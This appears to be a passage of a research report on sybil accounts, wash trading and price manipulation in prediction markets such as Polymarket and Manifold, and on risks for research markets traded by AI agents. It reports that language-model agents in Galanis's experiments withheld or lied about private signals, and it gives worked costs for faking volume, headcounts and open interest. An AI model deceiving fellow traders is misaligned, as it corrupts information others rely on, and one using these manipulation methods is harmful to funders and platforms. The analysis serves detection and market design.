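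The site has also paid some users in real money. Manifold's *Above the Fold Partner Program Dev Insights* describes a program that paid question creators $0.10 for each unique trader on a market, $1 for each new signup and $10 if that person came back to trade on five days. At those rates, a hypothetical creator who got a hundred fake signups past the site's checks and had each of them trade on five days would have collected at least $1,000.

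*Manifold Markets isn't very good* makes the most direct claim of abuse. It says that users could gamble their way into negative equity, abandon the account and open another, which is the debt version of the endowment transfer. It adds that the site "actively fought" puppet accounts but people still used them, and that several of the highest earners of all time turned out to have done so. The author had used the site on about 400 consecutive days and was well placed to hear of such cases. The post supports the claim that some people did this, but it names no accounts and gives no figures from which to estimate how many.

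Manifold has since stopped accounts from going into debt in this way and has cut its bonuses. According to a comment on another forum post, *You probably want to donate any Manifold currency this week*, the site's change of business model required much tighter control over the supply of mana, because subsidies and free mana had previously given traders a positive average return. An operator with many accounts would have had more chances to collect that return.

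The rewards for cheating have also shrunk. Osieczanek reports in *Manifold Markets Review* that the site retired its real-money feature in March 2025, leaving charitable donations as the only way to take mana off the platform. New accounts also no longer receive the whole welcome bonus at once, if FantasyLabs' promotional page *Manifold Markets Promo Code* is right. It describes a bonus of 1,000 mana given in three steps. Users get only 100 mana for signing up, and another step requires them to verify personal details such as a phone number, so a fake account that stops at signup gets a tenth of the bonus.

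Other platforms have rules against the same practices. Xmarket's *Account and manipulation guidelines* allow one pseudonymous account and other clearly labelled ones, as long as they don't benefit the user's main account. They warn against repeatedly using several accounts to collect unique-trader bonuses, and against funnelling signup bonuses, referral bonuses or daily-streak rewards into a main account. The guidelines apply equally to friends' accounts and other coordinated behaviour, which makes sense because two friends can also transfer credit by placing opposite bets. The detail of these rules suggests that Xmarket expects such abuse or has already seen it, but doesn't show how often it occurs or how much it costs.

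## Wash trading measured on crypto prediction markets

Rules like Xmarket's show which abuses a platform is trying to prevent, but not how often they happen. Polymarket, a large prediction market that runs on cryptocurrency, provides better evidence of their frequency. It settles trades on a public blockchain, where anyone can see the price, the size and the wallets on both sides. A wallet is a blockchain account, and one person can open as many as they like.

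Polymarket uses an order book instead of an automated market maker, and since April 2023 it has blocked wallets from trading with themselves. An operator therefore needs at least two wallets to wash trade there, whereas one account is enough under the LMSR.

### How much volume was suspect

Sirolly, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Network-Based Detection of Wash Trading*, examined every order-book trade on Polymarket from November 2022 to 12 October 2025. The data cover 67.7 million trades by 1.33 million wallets in 102,532 markets. Traders exchanged 29.0 billion shares for $15.5 billion. The method flags a trade when both wallets usually close their positions and deal mainly with other wallets that do the same. Flagged trades account for 24.2% of shares traded. Sirolly, Ma and colleagues (2026) kept this figure when they revised the working paper in January.

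Nobody has a list of the actual wash trades to check the estimate against, so the estimate depends on how strict the test is. A very strict cut-off lowers it to 18.0%, and a looser one, which the researchers still consider conservative, raises it to 29.2%.

The flagged share began to climb in July 2024 and reached nearly 60% of weekly volume in December 2024. It stayed high until late April 2025, then fell below 5% for most of the summer. In the first week of October 2025, just before the data end, it rose to about 20%. To explain the low summer share, Sirolly and colleagues suggest that Polymarket may have acted against wash traders, or that the traders may have changed their habits so that the method no longer caught them.

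It also varied by subject.

| Category | Flagged share of all volume | Highest week |
|---|---|---|
| Sports | 45% | 90% (October 2024) |
| Elections | 17% | 95% (March 2025) |
| Politics | 12% | 60% (December 2024) |
| Crypto | 3% | 21% (October 2025) |

Very few markets are close to the platform-wide average. Fewer than 10% of markets had any flagged trades, and most of the fifty largest were either at least 90% or at most 10% wash trading. For example, the method flags 93.0% of the 378 million shares traded on whether the Sacramento Kings would win the 2025 basketball championship. Discounting every market's volume by a quarter would therefore be far too large a correction for most markets, though far too small for a few.

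A result of zero can also be misleading, because the method records no wash trading when it can't find a cut-off that cleanly separates suspected wash traders from everyone else. This happened in the three largest markets, which were on whether Donald Trump would win the 2024 presidential election, whether Kamala Harris would win it, and whether Trump would be inaugurated. These markets may have contained some wash trading mixed in with a great deal of honest trading.

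### What it cost the operators

The clearest example of cheap wash trading is a network of 1,028 wallets that Sirolly and colleagues linked through direct money transfers. Starting in October 2024, these wallets traded 792 million shares for $407 million, almost entirely with each other and in sports markets. Together they lost $511.31, or about $1.26 per million dollars traded. In the last week of October 2024, they produced 70% of the dollar volume in Polymarket's sports markets.

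They could do this because they reused the same money. In one market, on whether the Republican candidate would win Pennsylvania by 1.0 to 1.5 percentage points, two of the wallets passed a block of 7,291 "no" shares back and forth at 98.3 cents each. They made 90 trades in half an hour, which added about 656,000 shares, or $645,000, to the recorded volume. Based on the prices in the trade records, they needed roughly $14,500 of capital. The average replication question described earlier attracted about 108 transactions in two weeks, so a pair trading at this rate could nearly double that question's activity in half an hour.

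The two wallets stopped trading with each other when a stranger's order matched one of theirs. One closed its position with a third wallet in the network and the other sold to outsiders, so neither was left with shares it hadn't meant to keep. An operator runs the same risk under the LMSR when somebody trades between the two legs of a round trip.

Sirolly and colleagues describe many other groups of wallets, which they found through similar names, similar trading records or repeated trades with each other. Some of the largest and most varied groups appear below, under the researchers' labels.

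| Group | Wallets | Shares (millions) | Value ($ millions) | Group's profit or loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linked sports network | 1,028 | 792 | 407 | −$511 |
| Carti | 205 | 139 | 139 | −$7,618 |
| Fantasy | 514 | 109 | 109 | +$1,347 |
| TwoTrade | 890 | 82 | 79 | +$1,469 |
| Lander | 109,142 | 933 | 80 | −$64,160 |
| TenChar | 43,011 | 188 | 1 | −$9,873 |
| monasa | 1,816 | 21 | 0.1 | −$2,419 |

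Most wash-trading groups lost a little money. The researchers attribute this to outsiders who intercepted orders, since wash traders have no information and the outsiders may well have some. The two groups that made money had sometimes left positions open until the market settled. In the Fantasy group, individual wallets gained or lost an average of $17,134, but one wallet's loss was usually another's gain, so the group almost broke even. A wallet's profit record is therefore weak evidence of whether its operator took a risk.

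The 152,000 wallets in the Lander and TenChar groups make up about 11% of all the wallets that had ever traded on Polymarket. The average Lander wallet traded only about 16,600 shares, and the average TenChar wallet about 8,500. An operator who cared only about volume could have produced it with far fewer wallets, so these groups look like attempts to create many accounts that each seem active. This is an inference from the pattern, since nobody has identified the operators or their reasons. A count of traders would have been badly wrong on Polymarket, and it is no more reliable than volume as a measure of interest.

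### Why shares below a cent inflate volume

Polymarket reports volume as a number of shares but puts a dollar sign in front of it. The figure is close to the amount spent when shares cost nearly a dollar, but far exceeds it when they cost a fraction of a cent. A trader with $1,000 can buy 2,000 shares at 50 cents, or a million at a tenth of a cent, the lowest price Polymarket allows. The second purchase adds 500 times as much to reported volume.

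One wallet, displayed as monasa, used this method in a market on whether three parties would form the next German government. It started with about 15,000 shares worth roughly $30. Over about four hours it completed 280 rounds of trades, each time selling 12,000 shares to a new set of three wallets and buying them back. The recorded volume came to 6.7 million shares. About $10,000 changed hands, but Polymarket would display this volume as $6.7 million.

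Cheap shares can also raise a whole market's rank by share volume. A market on whether Nicolae Ciucă would win the 2024 Romanian presidential election had the fifth-highest share volume in Polymarket's history, at 326.5 million, although traders had paid only $2.6 million for those shares. The method flags 98.5% of this volume. The next market on the list, on whether Volodymyr Zelenskyy would wear a suit before July, had a volume of 242.2 million shares, for which traders had paid about sixty times as much.

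Counting dollars instead of shares would only partly solve the problem. Sirolly and colleagues separately counted four simple patterns of wash trading, such as two wallets reversing a trade within three minutes, and found that they made up about 14% of the shares traded and about 7% of the dollars. The linked sports network's $407 million was also actual dollar volume. An operator who needs dollar volume can trade shares priced close to a dollar, which takes more capital, but the operator can still reuse that capital many times.

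### The incentives on Polymarket

Sirolly and colleagues name three features of Polymarket that made wash trading easy or potentially profitable. At the time, it didn't check users' identities, so one person could trade through thousands of wallets. It also charged no transaction fees. Finally, many traders expected it to launch its own cryptocurrency token and give some of the tokens to past users. Platforms that hold such giveaways, known as airdrops, often give more to people who have traded more, so traders who expect one have a reason to build up volume even before the platform has promised anything.

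The hope of an airdrop is a plausible but unproven motive for the wash trading. CoinDesk, a cryptocurrency news site, reported on 24 October 2025 that Polymarket had confirmed plans for a token and an airdrop. The jump in wash trading came about three weeks earlier, so the announcement can't have caused it, though rumours might have. Expectations of an airdrop went back to 2024 and don't by themselves explain why flagged trading almost disappeared in the summer of 2025.

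The effect of having no fees is easier to assess because it can be calculated. If Polymarket had charged 1% of the value of each trade, the linked sports network would have paid about $4 million to produce its $407 million of volume. Even a 0.01% fee would have cost it about $40,700, or eighty times what it lost. An operator expecting a valuable token might still have paid the smaller fee. Polymarket has since introduced fees in at least some markets. *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets* (Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe, 2026) uses data up to March 2026 and separates markets with reported fees from those without.

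Operators could also use wash trades to bring a question to people's attention, because Polymarket's home page listed markets by their volume over the past 24 hours by default. Sirolly and colleagues add that observers often take high volume as a sign that a price reflects the views of a larger crowd. Someone who wanted a price to be believed could therefore gain from faking volume even if no one paid for it directly.

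Kalshi, a prediction market that takes ordinary money and verifies its users' identities, began paying for volume in September 2025. Its programme counts only trades at prices between 3 and 97 cents. If rewards depend on the number of shares, this limit makes inflating volume more expensive. A trader can get 500 times as many shares for the same money at a tenth of a cent as at 50 cents, but only about 17 times as many at 3 cents. Together with identity checks, the limit rules out the cheapest methods seen on Polymarket, but two verified friends can still trade with each other at 50 cents.

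The platform itself may sometimes want the volume. Cong and co-authors, cited by Sirolly and colleagues, estimated that wash trading made up more than 70% of reported volume on unregulated cryptocurrency exchanges. They suspected that exchanges were inflating their own figures to climb in public rankings. Amiram and co-authors later found more apparent wash trading where exchanges faced more competition, which fits that suspicion. The operator of a research market could be similarly tempted if its funders judged the project by its trading volume, although no evidence shows that this has happened.

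Comparisons across markets need care because the tests differ so much. Von Wachter and co-authors searched for closed loops and rapid resales on OpenSea, a marketplace for digital artworks, and found that 2.04% of sales in 52 large collections closely matched the definition of wash trading. They called this a lower bound. The gap between this figure and 70% may be due as much to the narrow search as to differences in how people behaved on the two kinds of platform.

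### Why the estimates disagree

Published estimates of wash trading on Polymarket alone range from about 1% to a third. The highest is a 2024 figure from Chaos Labs, a crypto research firm. *The Anatomy of a Decentralized Prediction Market* (Dubach, 2026) covers 600 markets over four weeks in February and March 2026. *Whether Is Not When* (Fan, Sun and Zhao, 2026) applies Sirolly and colleagues' method to trading up to September 2026 on geopolitical questions, many of which asked whether an event would happen by a deadline. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe removed suspicious wallets from their data before studying returns.

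| Source | What the figure describes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Chaos Labs | Volume and users, in the presidential market and across the platform | About one third |
| Sirolly and colleagues | All shares traded, November 2022 to October 2025 | 24.2% |
| Fan and colleagues | Shares traded in the markets they studied | 13.8% |
| Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe | Money spent by buyers with few trading partners | 3.9% |
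| Dubach | The median market among 600 | 0.97% |

Dubach's figure is for the median market, while Sirolly and colleagues' 24.2% is for all volume combined, so the two don't contradict each other. Sirolly and colleagues flagged trades in fewer than 10% of markets, so their median is zero, slightly below Dubach's. Dubach's most affected market reached 22.2%, well below the 90% or more that Sirolly and colleagues found in many large markets.

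His test is also much narrower. It flags a trade if the same wallet is on both sides, or if two wallets trade and then swap roles in the same market within 128 blockchain blocks, or about four minutes. It would catch the pair in the Pennsylvania market but miss an operator who passed shares along a chain of wallets. His sample also differs, since 58% of his markets concerned cryptocurrency, the category where Sirolly and colleagues found the least wash trading. Dubach calls his figure a lower bound, which is probably right overall. But some of the trades he flags may be honest, because two strangers can also trade in both directions within four minutes, particularly if one is a professional who constantly offers to buy and sell.

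Fan and colleagues' 13.8% is close to the 12% that Sirolly and colleagues found for politics, but the two studies judged wallets differently. Sirolly and colleagues looked at each wallet's trading across the whole platform, because two unrelated wallets may happen to open and close positions with each other in one thin market but are unlikely to do so everywhere. Fan and colleagues looked only at trading in the markets they were studying. With less information about each wallet, they may have flagged more honest traders or missed wash traders who were mostly active elsewhere.

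The figure from Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe comes from a filter and isn't meant as an estimate of wash trading. They exclude purchases by any wallet whose trading is heavily concentrated among a few partners. These wallets make up 17.7% of the total but only 3.9% of the money spent. A new wallet that has traded with only one other is automatically excluded, which helps explain why the filter catches so many small wallets. An operator who spread its trading evenly over three or more of its own wallets would pass.

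Chaos Labs' estimate is the hardest to assess because the firm's report wasn't public and is known through an article in *Fortune*. According to the article, wash trading was likely to account for about a third of the volume, both in the presidential market and on the platform as a whole. The platform-wide figure is not far from Sirolly and colleagues' results. The presidential figure conflicts with their finding of no wash trading in the largest election markets, but they found none only because their method couldn't separate the two kinds of trader there. The true share in those markets could be anywhere from zero to a third, or higher.

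All these figures also go out of date quickly. Fan and colleagues put Polymarket's total volume up to September 2026 at about $110 billion, counting each share as one dollar. Sirolly and colleagues' data contain 29.0 billion shares, so their estimate covers only about the first quarter of that trading. The proportion of volume they flagged changed so much from one season to the next that 24.2% is not a reliable estimate of the current rate.

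### What happens if research markets reward volume

A funder might assume that the busiest questions in a research market are the most important and replicate them first. It would then be allocating laboratory time by trading activity, as Polymarket's home page allocates attention. If trading were free and anyone could register any number of agents, the market would share two more of the features that made wash trading cheap. Extra computing credits for the most active agents would closely resemble an airdrop. If a funder announced such a reward, or operators merely expected one, they would have a reason to trade with themselves months in advance.

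Cheap shares would be a problem under the LMSR too. With b = 100, buying 70.3 yes shares costs an operator 41.2 credits at a starting price of 0.50, but only 1.0 credit at a starting price of 0.01. Few replication questions trade that low, but a question with many possible answers, such as which of fifty candidate drugs will work best, would have plenty of cheap shares. A sponsor can remove this advantage by measuring volume in credits, although round trips would still be free without a fee.

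Sirolly and colleagues suggest relying on open interest instead of volume, at least until platforms can identify wash trades quickly. Open interest is the value of the positions that traders still hold in unsettled markets. When one wallet sells its shares to another, volume rises but open interest stays the same. Open interest rises when two traders take opposite sides of a new bet and lock up a dollar between them. An operator can reuse the same dollar in a thousand trades to inflate volume, but has to lock up more money to keep raising open interest.

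By early January 2025, more than half of the wallets that had ever traded on Polymarket had made their first trade in the two months since the US election, yet open interest showed no matching increase. This gap is partly innocent, because the huge election markets had just closed and released the money held in them. Comparing individual markets gives stronger evidence. Among those with at least a million shares traded, a high ratio of volume to open interest was strongly associated with flagged trades. A high ratio alone does not prove wash trading, because legitimate trading programs also buy and sell rapidly without holding much.

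Open interest is harder to inflate, but an operator with enough money can do it. Polymarket lets anyone exchange a dollar for one yes share and one no share, which adds a dollar to open interest. This requires no trading partner and carries no risk, because the pair can be exchanged back for a dollar. An operator with $1 million could add that amount to a market's open interest just before a funder checked it, then withdraw the money. If the funder used a monthly average, the operator would have to leave the money there for the month, which would cost about $4,100 at an interest rate of 5% a year. The sports network lost $1.26 for each million dollars of volume.

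This protection is much weaker in a research market that uses free credits, because the operator loses no interest by tying them up. If each new account receives 100 credits, an operator with a hundred accounts could hold 10,000 credits in equal numbers of yes and no shares until the question is settled. The market would show 10,000 credits of open interest, and the operator would get all its credits back whatever the result. The sponsor could ignore matching yes and no shares held by the same account, but the operator would only have to keep them in separate accounts.

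## Faking consensus in a thin market

A funder who sees a price of 0.80 and twenty traders holding yes shares in the anagram market will probably trust that price more than one set by a single buyer. The price suggests how likely the finding is to replicate, and the number of traders suggests how many of them reached that view separately. An operator with sybil accounts can fake both signals, but the costs of faking each are very different.

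### Price and headcount

An operator that splits a purchase among several accounts pays the same total cost under the LMSR. If twenty accounts buy equal numbers of yes shares to raise the price from 0.50 to 0.80 at b = 100, the first pays 3.5 credits and the last pays 5.5. The trade record then shows twenty small buyers raising the price, as if twenty readers had each found the paper convincing. The operator still has to hold the shares and risk losing its money.

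Faking a one-sided headcount carries no such risk. The operator can buy one yes share in each of 99 accounts and 99 no shares in one more, alternating the purchases so that the price stays near 0.50. It pays 99 credits for holdings that return 99 credits whatever the outcome. A list of positions would appear to show 99 traders who believe the finding and one who doesn't. The price of about 0.50 might puzzle a careful reader, but a funder that ranked questions by number of traders wouldn't notice it. If the platform counts everyone who has ever traded, each account can buy a share and sell it straight back, so the operator doesn't have to tie up its credits.

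In the 2023 Manifold market "Whales vs. Minnows", the number of traders was itself worth money. The market, created by the user Isaac King, asked whether traders would hold at least 10,000 yes shares for every trader holding no shares. Each newcomer with a single no share therefore meant the other side had to hold 10,000 more yes shares. Accrue lists 1,366 traders on the question, nearly as many as the 1,485 on whether Jimmy Carter would live to 100. Anyone betting on "no" had a reason to recruit friends or open extra accounts, so the count is a poor measure of how many people had a considered opinion. The listing doesn't separate real users from sybil accounts, so it is evidence only of the incentive. The 152,000 wallets in Polymarket's Lander and TenChar groups are better evidence that operators inflate trader counts.

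### Why a false price needs upkeep

A fake headcount is easier to maintain than a false price. Traders who recognise a false price can profit by trading against it, but they make no money by challenging a fake headcount, so it lasts until the operator removes it.

Suppose the true chance is 50% and other traders return the price to 0.50 every time the operator pushes it to 0.80. Five pushes cost the operator 458 credits (91.6 each), and it expects to lose 112 of those to the other traders.

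However, the other traders need 47.0 credits for each correction. A trader with 25 credits can bring the price down only from 0.80 to 0.62, and someone else has to correct the rest. They must also do so before the funder checks the price. An operator who knows when that will happen can push the price up a few minutes beforehand, and in a market with eight trades a day, one push will often be enough.

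### The 817-market experiment

Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, measured how long false prices last by placing random bets in Manifold markets. Between December 2023 and April 2024, they randomly assigned 817 markets to three groups. They placed a single bet in each market in the first two groups, buying yes shares to raise the price by 5 percentage points in one group and no shares to lower it by 5 points in the other. The third group received no bets. They excluded markets with fewer than ten traders and those where the bet would have cost more than 200 units of play money, or about $2. They then recorded prices every hour for 30 days and once more after 60 days.

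The direction of the bets was random, so without them the two groups would have had similar average prices. The gap between the groups' actual average prices shows how much of the manipulation's effect remained.

| Time after the bet | Gap between the groups (points) | Share undone |
|---|---|---|
| Immediately | 10.0 | 0% |
| 7 days | 7.5 | 25% |
| 30 days | 6.9 | 31% |
| 60 days | 5.6 | 44% |

By day 60 some markets had settled, so the bets could no longer affect their prices. Among those still open, the gap was 5.9 points. A bet costing no more than $2 had therefore shifted the average price by nearly 3 points for two months. Much of the trading on the site comes from bots looking for mispriced markets, so fast automated traders don't guarantee a quick correction.

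Some kinds of market resisted better than others. The table compares how much of the gap disappeared within a week. The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the feature had no effect.

| Feature of the market | Undone where present or high | Undone where absent or low | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trading in the previous 24 hours | 51% | 19% | 0.041 |
| Same question on Metaculus, another forecasting site | 47% | 23% | 0.096 |
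| Number of traders | 33% | 17% | 0.056 |
| Number of comments | 31% | 16% | 0.071 |
| Total volume | 31% | 19% | 0.191 |

Only the difference for recent trading is significant at the 5% level. Rasooly and Rozzi also couldn't assign these features at random, so busy markets may resist manipulation for some other reason. But every difference is in the same direction, and none of the features fully protected a market. The quarter of markets with the most traders averaged 56 each, close to the 65 per question in the human replication market described earlier, and their prices still recovered only 37% in a week. A market with three AI agents would have been too small to include in the experiment.

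Rasooly and Rozzi explain the slow recovery with a model in which traders dislike risk, so they bet against a false price but stop before fully correcting it. In a simulation with eleven traders of widely differing opinions, only about 40% of a 5-point push disappeared. More of it disappeared with more traders. Less disappeared when traders took the price as evidence and moved their own estimates towards it, and none did when they simply adopted the price as their opinion.

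An operator could use sybil accounts to slow the correction of a manipulated price, since twenty apparent buyers would probably persuade other traders more than one would. This is conjecture, because Rasooly and Rozzi's experiment placed one bet per market and didn't vary the number of accounts. They think repeated bets could move prices more effectively than their single bets did, but they also expect very large pushes to look less credible and fade.

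Earlier evidence was more reassuring. In a 1998 study that Rasooly and Rozzi discuss, Camerer placed random bets on racehorses and cancelled them about 12 minutes later. The effect on the odds disappeared within about 20 minutes. But horses race repeatedly, so bettors may largely agree on what the odds should be. A replication study usually happens once, and few replication questions have a second public forecast to compare with the market price.

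The effects of manipulation also lasted when real money was at stake. Rasooly and Rozzi ran a smaller follow-up in 110 Manifold markets whose currency users could exchange for dollars. They pushed prices by 4 points at an average cost of $15.72. The price gap between the groups shrank, perhaps faster than in the first experiment, but prices in the "yes" group were still higher on each of the six days for which every market had data.

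### The case that manipulators help

Hanson and Oprea (2009) make the opposing case in *A manipulator can aid prediction market accuracy*. They argue that better-informed traders can profit from someone who spends money to hold a price away from the truth. If traders expect a manipulator, they have more reason to look for information, and the final price may be more accurate than it would have been without one.

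Manipulation may attract opposing traders even to small markets. The evidence is only anecdotal, but a commenter on the blog Astral Codex Ten describes a manipulation attempt that made a minor market the most popular on its site, because so many people came to take the manipulator's money. The commenter concludes that continuous manipulation is never cheap, however small the market.

The LMSR can reward traders for correcting a manipulated price without giving them more reason to gather new evidence. Suppose a trader could run a pilot of the anagram study for 15 credits, and the result would change its estimate from 50% to either 70% or 30%, with equal chances. If the market price is 0.50, the pilot is worth 8.2 credits on average, less than its cost, so the trader doesn't run it. Now suppose a known manipulator has pushed the price to 0.80. The trader can expect to earn 22.3 credits by returning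 it to 0.50 without a pilot, or 30.5 with one, before subtracting the pilot's cost. The pilot still adds only 8.2 credits, so the trader corrects the price without running it.

If the manipulator pushes the price back to 0.80 after the correction, the trader can profit from the same pilot again. The result is now worth 16.5 credits, which covers the pilot's cost. A single push therefore draws attention to a question, but no one has a reason to produce new evidence unless the manipulator keeps paying to move the price. The extra profit also disappears if another trader infers the pilot's result from the first correction and makes the second one first.

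The argument works in a research market only if other traders suspect manipulation, have information the price doesn't reflect, and have enough money to act before the funder does. They must also interpret each other's trades correctly. Rasooly and Rozzi place Hanson and Oprea's model in the "rational expectations" tradition, in which traders draw the right conclusions from prices.

A thin market of AI agents would meet some of these conditions. Agents can read a paper with little effort and trade at any hour, and if each has a budget like the £1,000 in Galanis's experiments, one agent can easily pay for a correction. It is harder to ensure that agents are suspicious, because an operator uses sybil accounts to make one buyer look like twenty informed ones. An agent that can't tell the difference may raise its estimate instead of selling. It is also unclear whether agents can work out the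 reason for a trade and whether they disagree often enough to correct a mistake.

### What AI agents learn from each other's trades

Galanis tested how well agents infer information from trades in markets without a manipulator. The answer to each question depended on three yes/no signals. Each of the three agents privately saw one or two of them, and together they always had enough information to find the answer. The study used eight models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and the open-weight Gemma and Qwen families. Eight of the twelve teams consisted of copies of one model, and the other four mixed different models. The first wave, in January 2026, had 1,772 markets.

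In the easiest version, each agent sees one signal and the answer is yes if at least two signals are yes. An agent that sees a yes should raise the price to 0.75. The next agent can infer that signal from the price, and if its own signal is also yes, it knows the answer is yes.

The hardest version requires an agent to learn from a trade that didn't happen. Each agent sees two of the three signals, and the answer is yes only if exactly two are yes. All three are yes, so the correct answer is no, but each agent sees two yeses and can't tell what the third signal is. The first two agents should leave the price at 0.50. If the signal hidden from the third agent had been a no, the second agent would have worked out that the answer was yes and raised the price to 1. Since the price didn't move, the third agent should infer that the hidden signal is also a yes and push the price to zero.

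In the two easier versions, the median market gave the correct outcome a probability of nearly 1. In the harder versions this fell to 0.73 and then to 0.50, which is no better than chance. Galanis ran another 576 markets in April 2026 with GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, then frontier models. The table shows how many markets ended within 0.1 of the correct price.

| Version | Four most capable January teams | April frontier teams |
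|---|---|---|
| Easy | 66.0% | 80.6% |
| Medium | 86.8% | 100% |
| Hard | 43.8% | 51.4% |
| Very hard | 22.2% | 16.7% |

The frontier models did better except in the hardest version. In that version, 66.0% of their markets ended close to 0.50 and 10.4% were confidently wrong, compared with 37.6% and 30.3% for all January teams together. Agents that pull every price back towards 0.50 would undo an operator's attempt to push the price, but they would also undo price changes made by an honest trader who had discovered something.

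Galanis also tested opening prices of 0.30, 0.50 and 0.70 and found no effect on average accuracy. This suggests that agents can overcome a misleading opening price when they have decisive information. The result is weaker evidence about sybil trading, because the opening price came from an uninformed market maker, whereas a sybil purchase looks like news from another trader.

Allowing agents to post public comments didn't improve accuracy. The agents were guarded in public, writing an average of 40 words there and 83.5 in private notes to themselves. Galanis had one of the models judge whether each comment revealed the agent's signal, withheld it or lied about it. Telling agents to maximise their profit over the whole market, instead of the current round, had no detectable effect on accuracy or deception. When Galanis showed a later wave of agents the first wave's results, including the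 finding that comments didn't affect accuracy, those agents withheld information or lied more often.

The timing of honest comments suggests that the agents weren't planning ahead. They revealed more in rounds 3, 6 and 9, the possible lengths of a market, even when they knew the market would last nine rounds. The first two agents in the trading order didn't become noticeably more honest on their last turns, when they had nothing to lose by being honest. An agent that doesn't plan ahead is unlikely to devise a bluff involving several accounts. But its operator could write the plan and give each account one simple instruction. This analysis covers the January models, so newer ones may plan better.

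There is little evidence that language-model traders coordinate without instructions to do so. Galanis cites two relevant studies. In simulations by Dou and co-authors, trading programs trained by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error, colluded with one another. Saxena and co-authors studied language models in asset markets and found that advanced models exploited weaker ones. Outcomes in those markets ranged from coordination on the asset's fundamental value to speculative bubbles. But honest traders should agree on fundamental value too, so that coordination isn't evidence that language models will fake a consensus.

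### Honest agents with the same mistakes

A market can show false agreement without a dishonest operator. Suppose twenty laboratories enter agents built on the same language model, and all twenty misread the anagram paper in the same way and put its chance of replication at 80%. If each agent can spend about 5 credits, together they will buy yes shares until the price is close to 0.80, and the trade record will look much like that of one operator with twenty accounts. None of them will correct the price, because they all think it is right. With larger budgets, the first agent would move the price to 0.80 alone, and the others would have no reason to trade. The number of buyers can therefore depend as much on budgets as on opinions.

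*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), a study of panels of AI judges, gives a formula for how much independent information such a group provides. Suppose n agents are equally accurate and the average correlation between their errors is r. If their errors were independent, averaging n estimates would divide the variance of the error by n. Correlated errors don't fully cancel, and the variance is 1 + (n − 1)r times as large as it would be with independence. The group therefore carries as much information as

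n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent agents. With r = 0.3, 100 agents count as about 3.3. Adding 900 more barely changes this, because the result can never exceed 1/r. A market price isn't a simple average, so the formula is only a guide to how much a headcount is worth.

In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) directly measured the correlation between models' forecasting errors, using probability estimates by GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for 568 settled Metaculus questions. The average correlation between two models was 0.77, so the three counted as about 1.2 independent forecasters, and adding more models with the same correlation could not raise that number above 1.3. Spiro quotes a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. At a correlation of 0.2, the 65 traders on an average replication question would count as 4.7 independent forecasters.

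The 0.77 probably overstates how often the models made the same mistake. Spiro measured each error as the difference between the forecast and an outcome of 0 or 1, so two forecasters who both correctly give an event a 60% chance will have identical errors whether or not it happens. But the models did share a bias, and all three overestimated the chance of "yes" by 7 to 14 points on average. Chakravorti and colleagues' simpler artificial traders showed a similar tendency, predicting replication every time.

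Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on 14,042 four-option multiple-choice questions with known answers, which avoid the problem of unpredictable outcomes. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random picks among the wrong options. Pairs of more accurate models agreed more often on wrong answers, even when they came from different companies. Replacing weak agents with better ones may therefore improve a market's accuracy without making its traders more independent.

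*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) finds an average correlation of 0.391 among nine models that judged how pairs of sentences were related. The nine were equivalent to 2.18 independent votes, and the first five supplied 90% of that. These correlations vary with the task, and none was measured on replication forecasts, so nobody yet knows the right value of r for a research market.

Running the same model repeatedly helps even less. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026), averaging ten separate forecasts by GPT-5.1 with a search tool reduced the mean squared error by 6.6%. If the runs differed only through independent random variation, averaging an unlimited number of them would reduce it by just 7.3%. An operator who runs a hundred honest copies of one agent therefore adds very little information beyond what one copy provides.

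Mixed groups often include a member with the right answer, but a majority vote can reject it. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of fifteen models answered correctly on 98.4% of questions. A majority vote was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. In a market, unlike a vote, a dissenting model can bet against the others and profit if it is right. But to move the price for long, it needs enough money to outlast them. If nineteen copies think 0.80 is correct, they will respond to the dissenter's sale by buying the price back up until their budgets run out.

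An operator might exploit this without opening any extra accounts. If it knew that a popular model gave too much weight to large samples, for example, it could write up a weak hypothesis in a way that emphasised its large sample. Honest copies of the model would then support the false price with their own money. This is conjecture, but a defence that looked only for accounts with a common owner would miss it.

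## Finding wash traders in trade and funding records

A platform has to work out which accounts belong together before it can discount fake volume or fake agreement. On an order book, the trade records show who traded with whom, and an operator that trades with itself shows up as a group of accounts that rarely trade with anyone else. The most thorough study of Polymarket looks for such groups, but its method doesn't work on an automated market maker, where every account trades only with the program.

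### Scoring wallets by their trading partners

An operator who wants a lot of volume has to recycle its money, so its wallets keep closing their positions. Sirolly and colleagues use this pattern to give each wallet a starting score, which is the fraction of its volume from markets where it closed a position at least once. They count a position as closed when the wallet's holding falls by at least 99.5% from its highest point since the last closure. A wallet that traded 900 shares in such markets and 100 in a market where it held its shares until settlement starts at 0.9.

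Closing a position isn't suspicious by itself. On Polymarket, positions that traders opened and later closed account for 66.8% of all shares traded, far more than the method flags. Many of these traders were taking a profit, cutting a loss or exploiting price differences between contracts.

The second step therefore brings in each wallet's trading partners. The method repeatedly replaces a wallet's score with the average of two numbers: its own starting score, and the average current score of its partners, weighted by how many shares it traded with each. The final scores satisfy

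x = ½(x0 + Bx)

where x0 lists the starting scores and B holds each partner's share of a wallet's volume. The same equation describes a model of how opinions spread, in which people partly stick to their first view and partly adopt the views of their acquaintances.

Suppose two colluding wallets always close their positions and trade only with each other. An honest dealer also always closes its positions, but it trades only with buyers who hold their shares until settlement and trade with no one else.

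| Update | Each colluding wallet | Honest dealer | Each buyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| First | 1 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Second | 1 | 0.750 | 0.250 |
| Third | 1 | 0.625 | 0.375 |
| Final | 1 | 0.667 | 0.333 |

The colluding wallets stay at 1 because each averages its own 1 with its partner's 1. The dealer's final score d and the buyers' final score h must satisfy d = ½(1 + h) and h = ½d, which gives d = 2/3 and h = 1/3. The dealer and the colluders started with the same score, and their final scores differ only because they traded with different partners.

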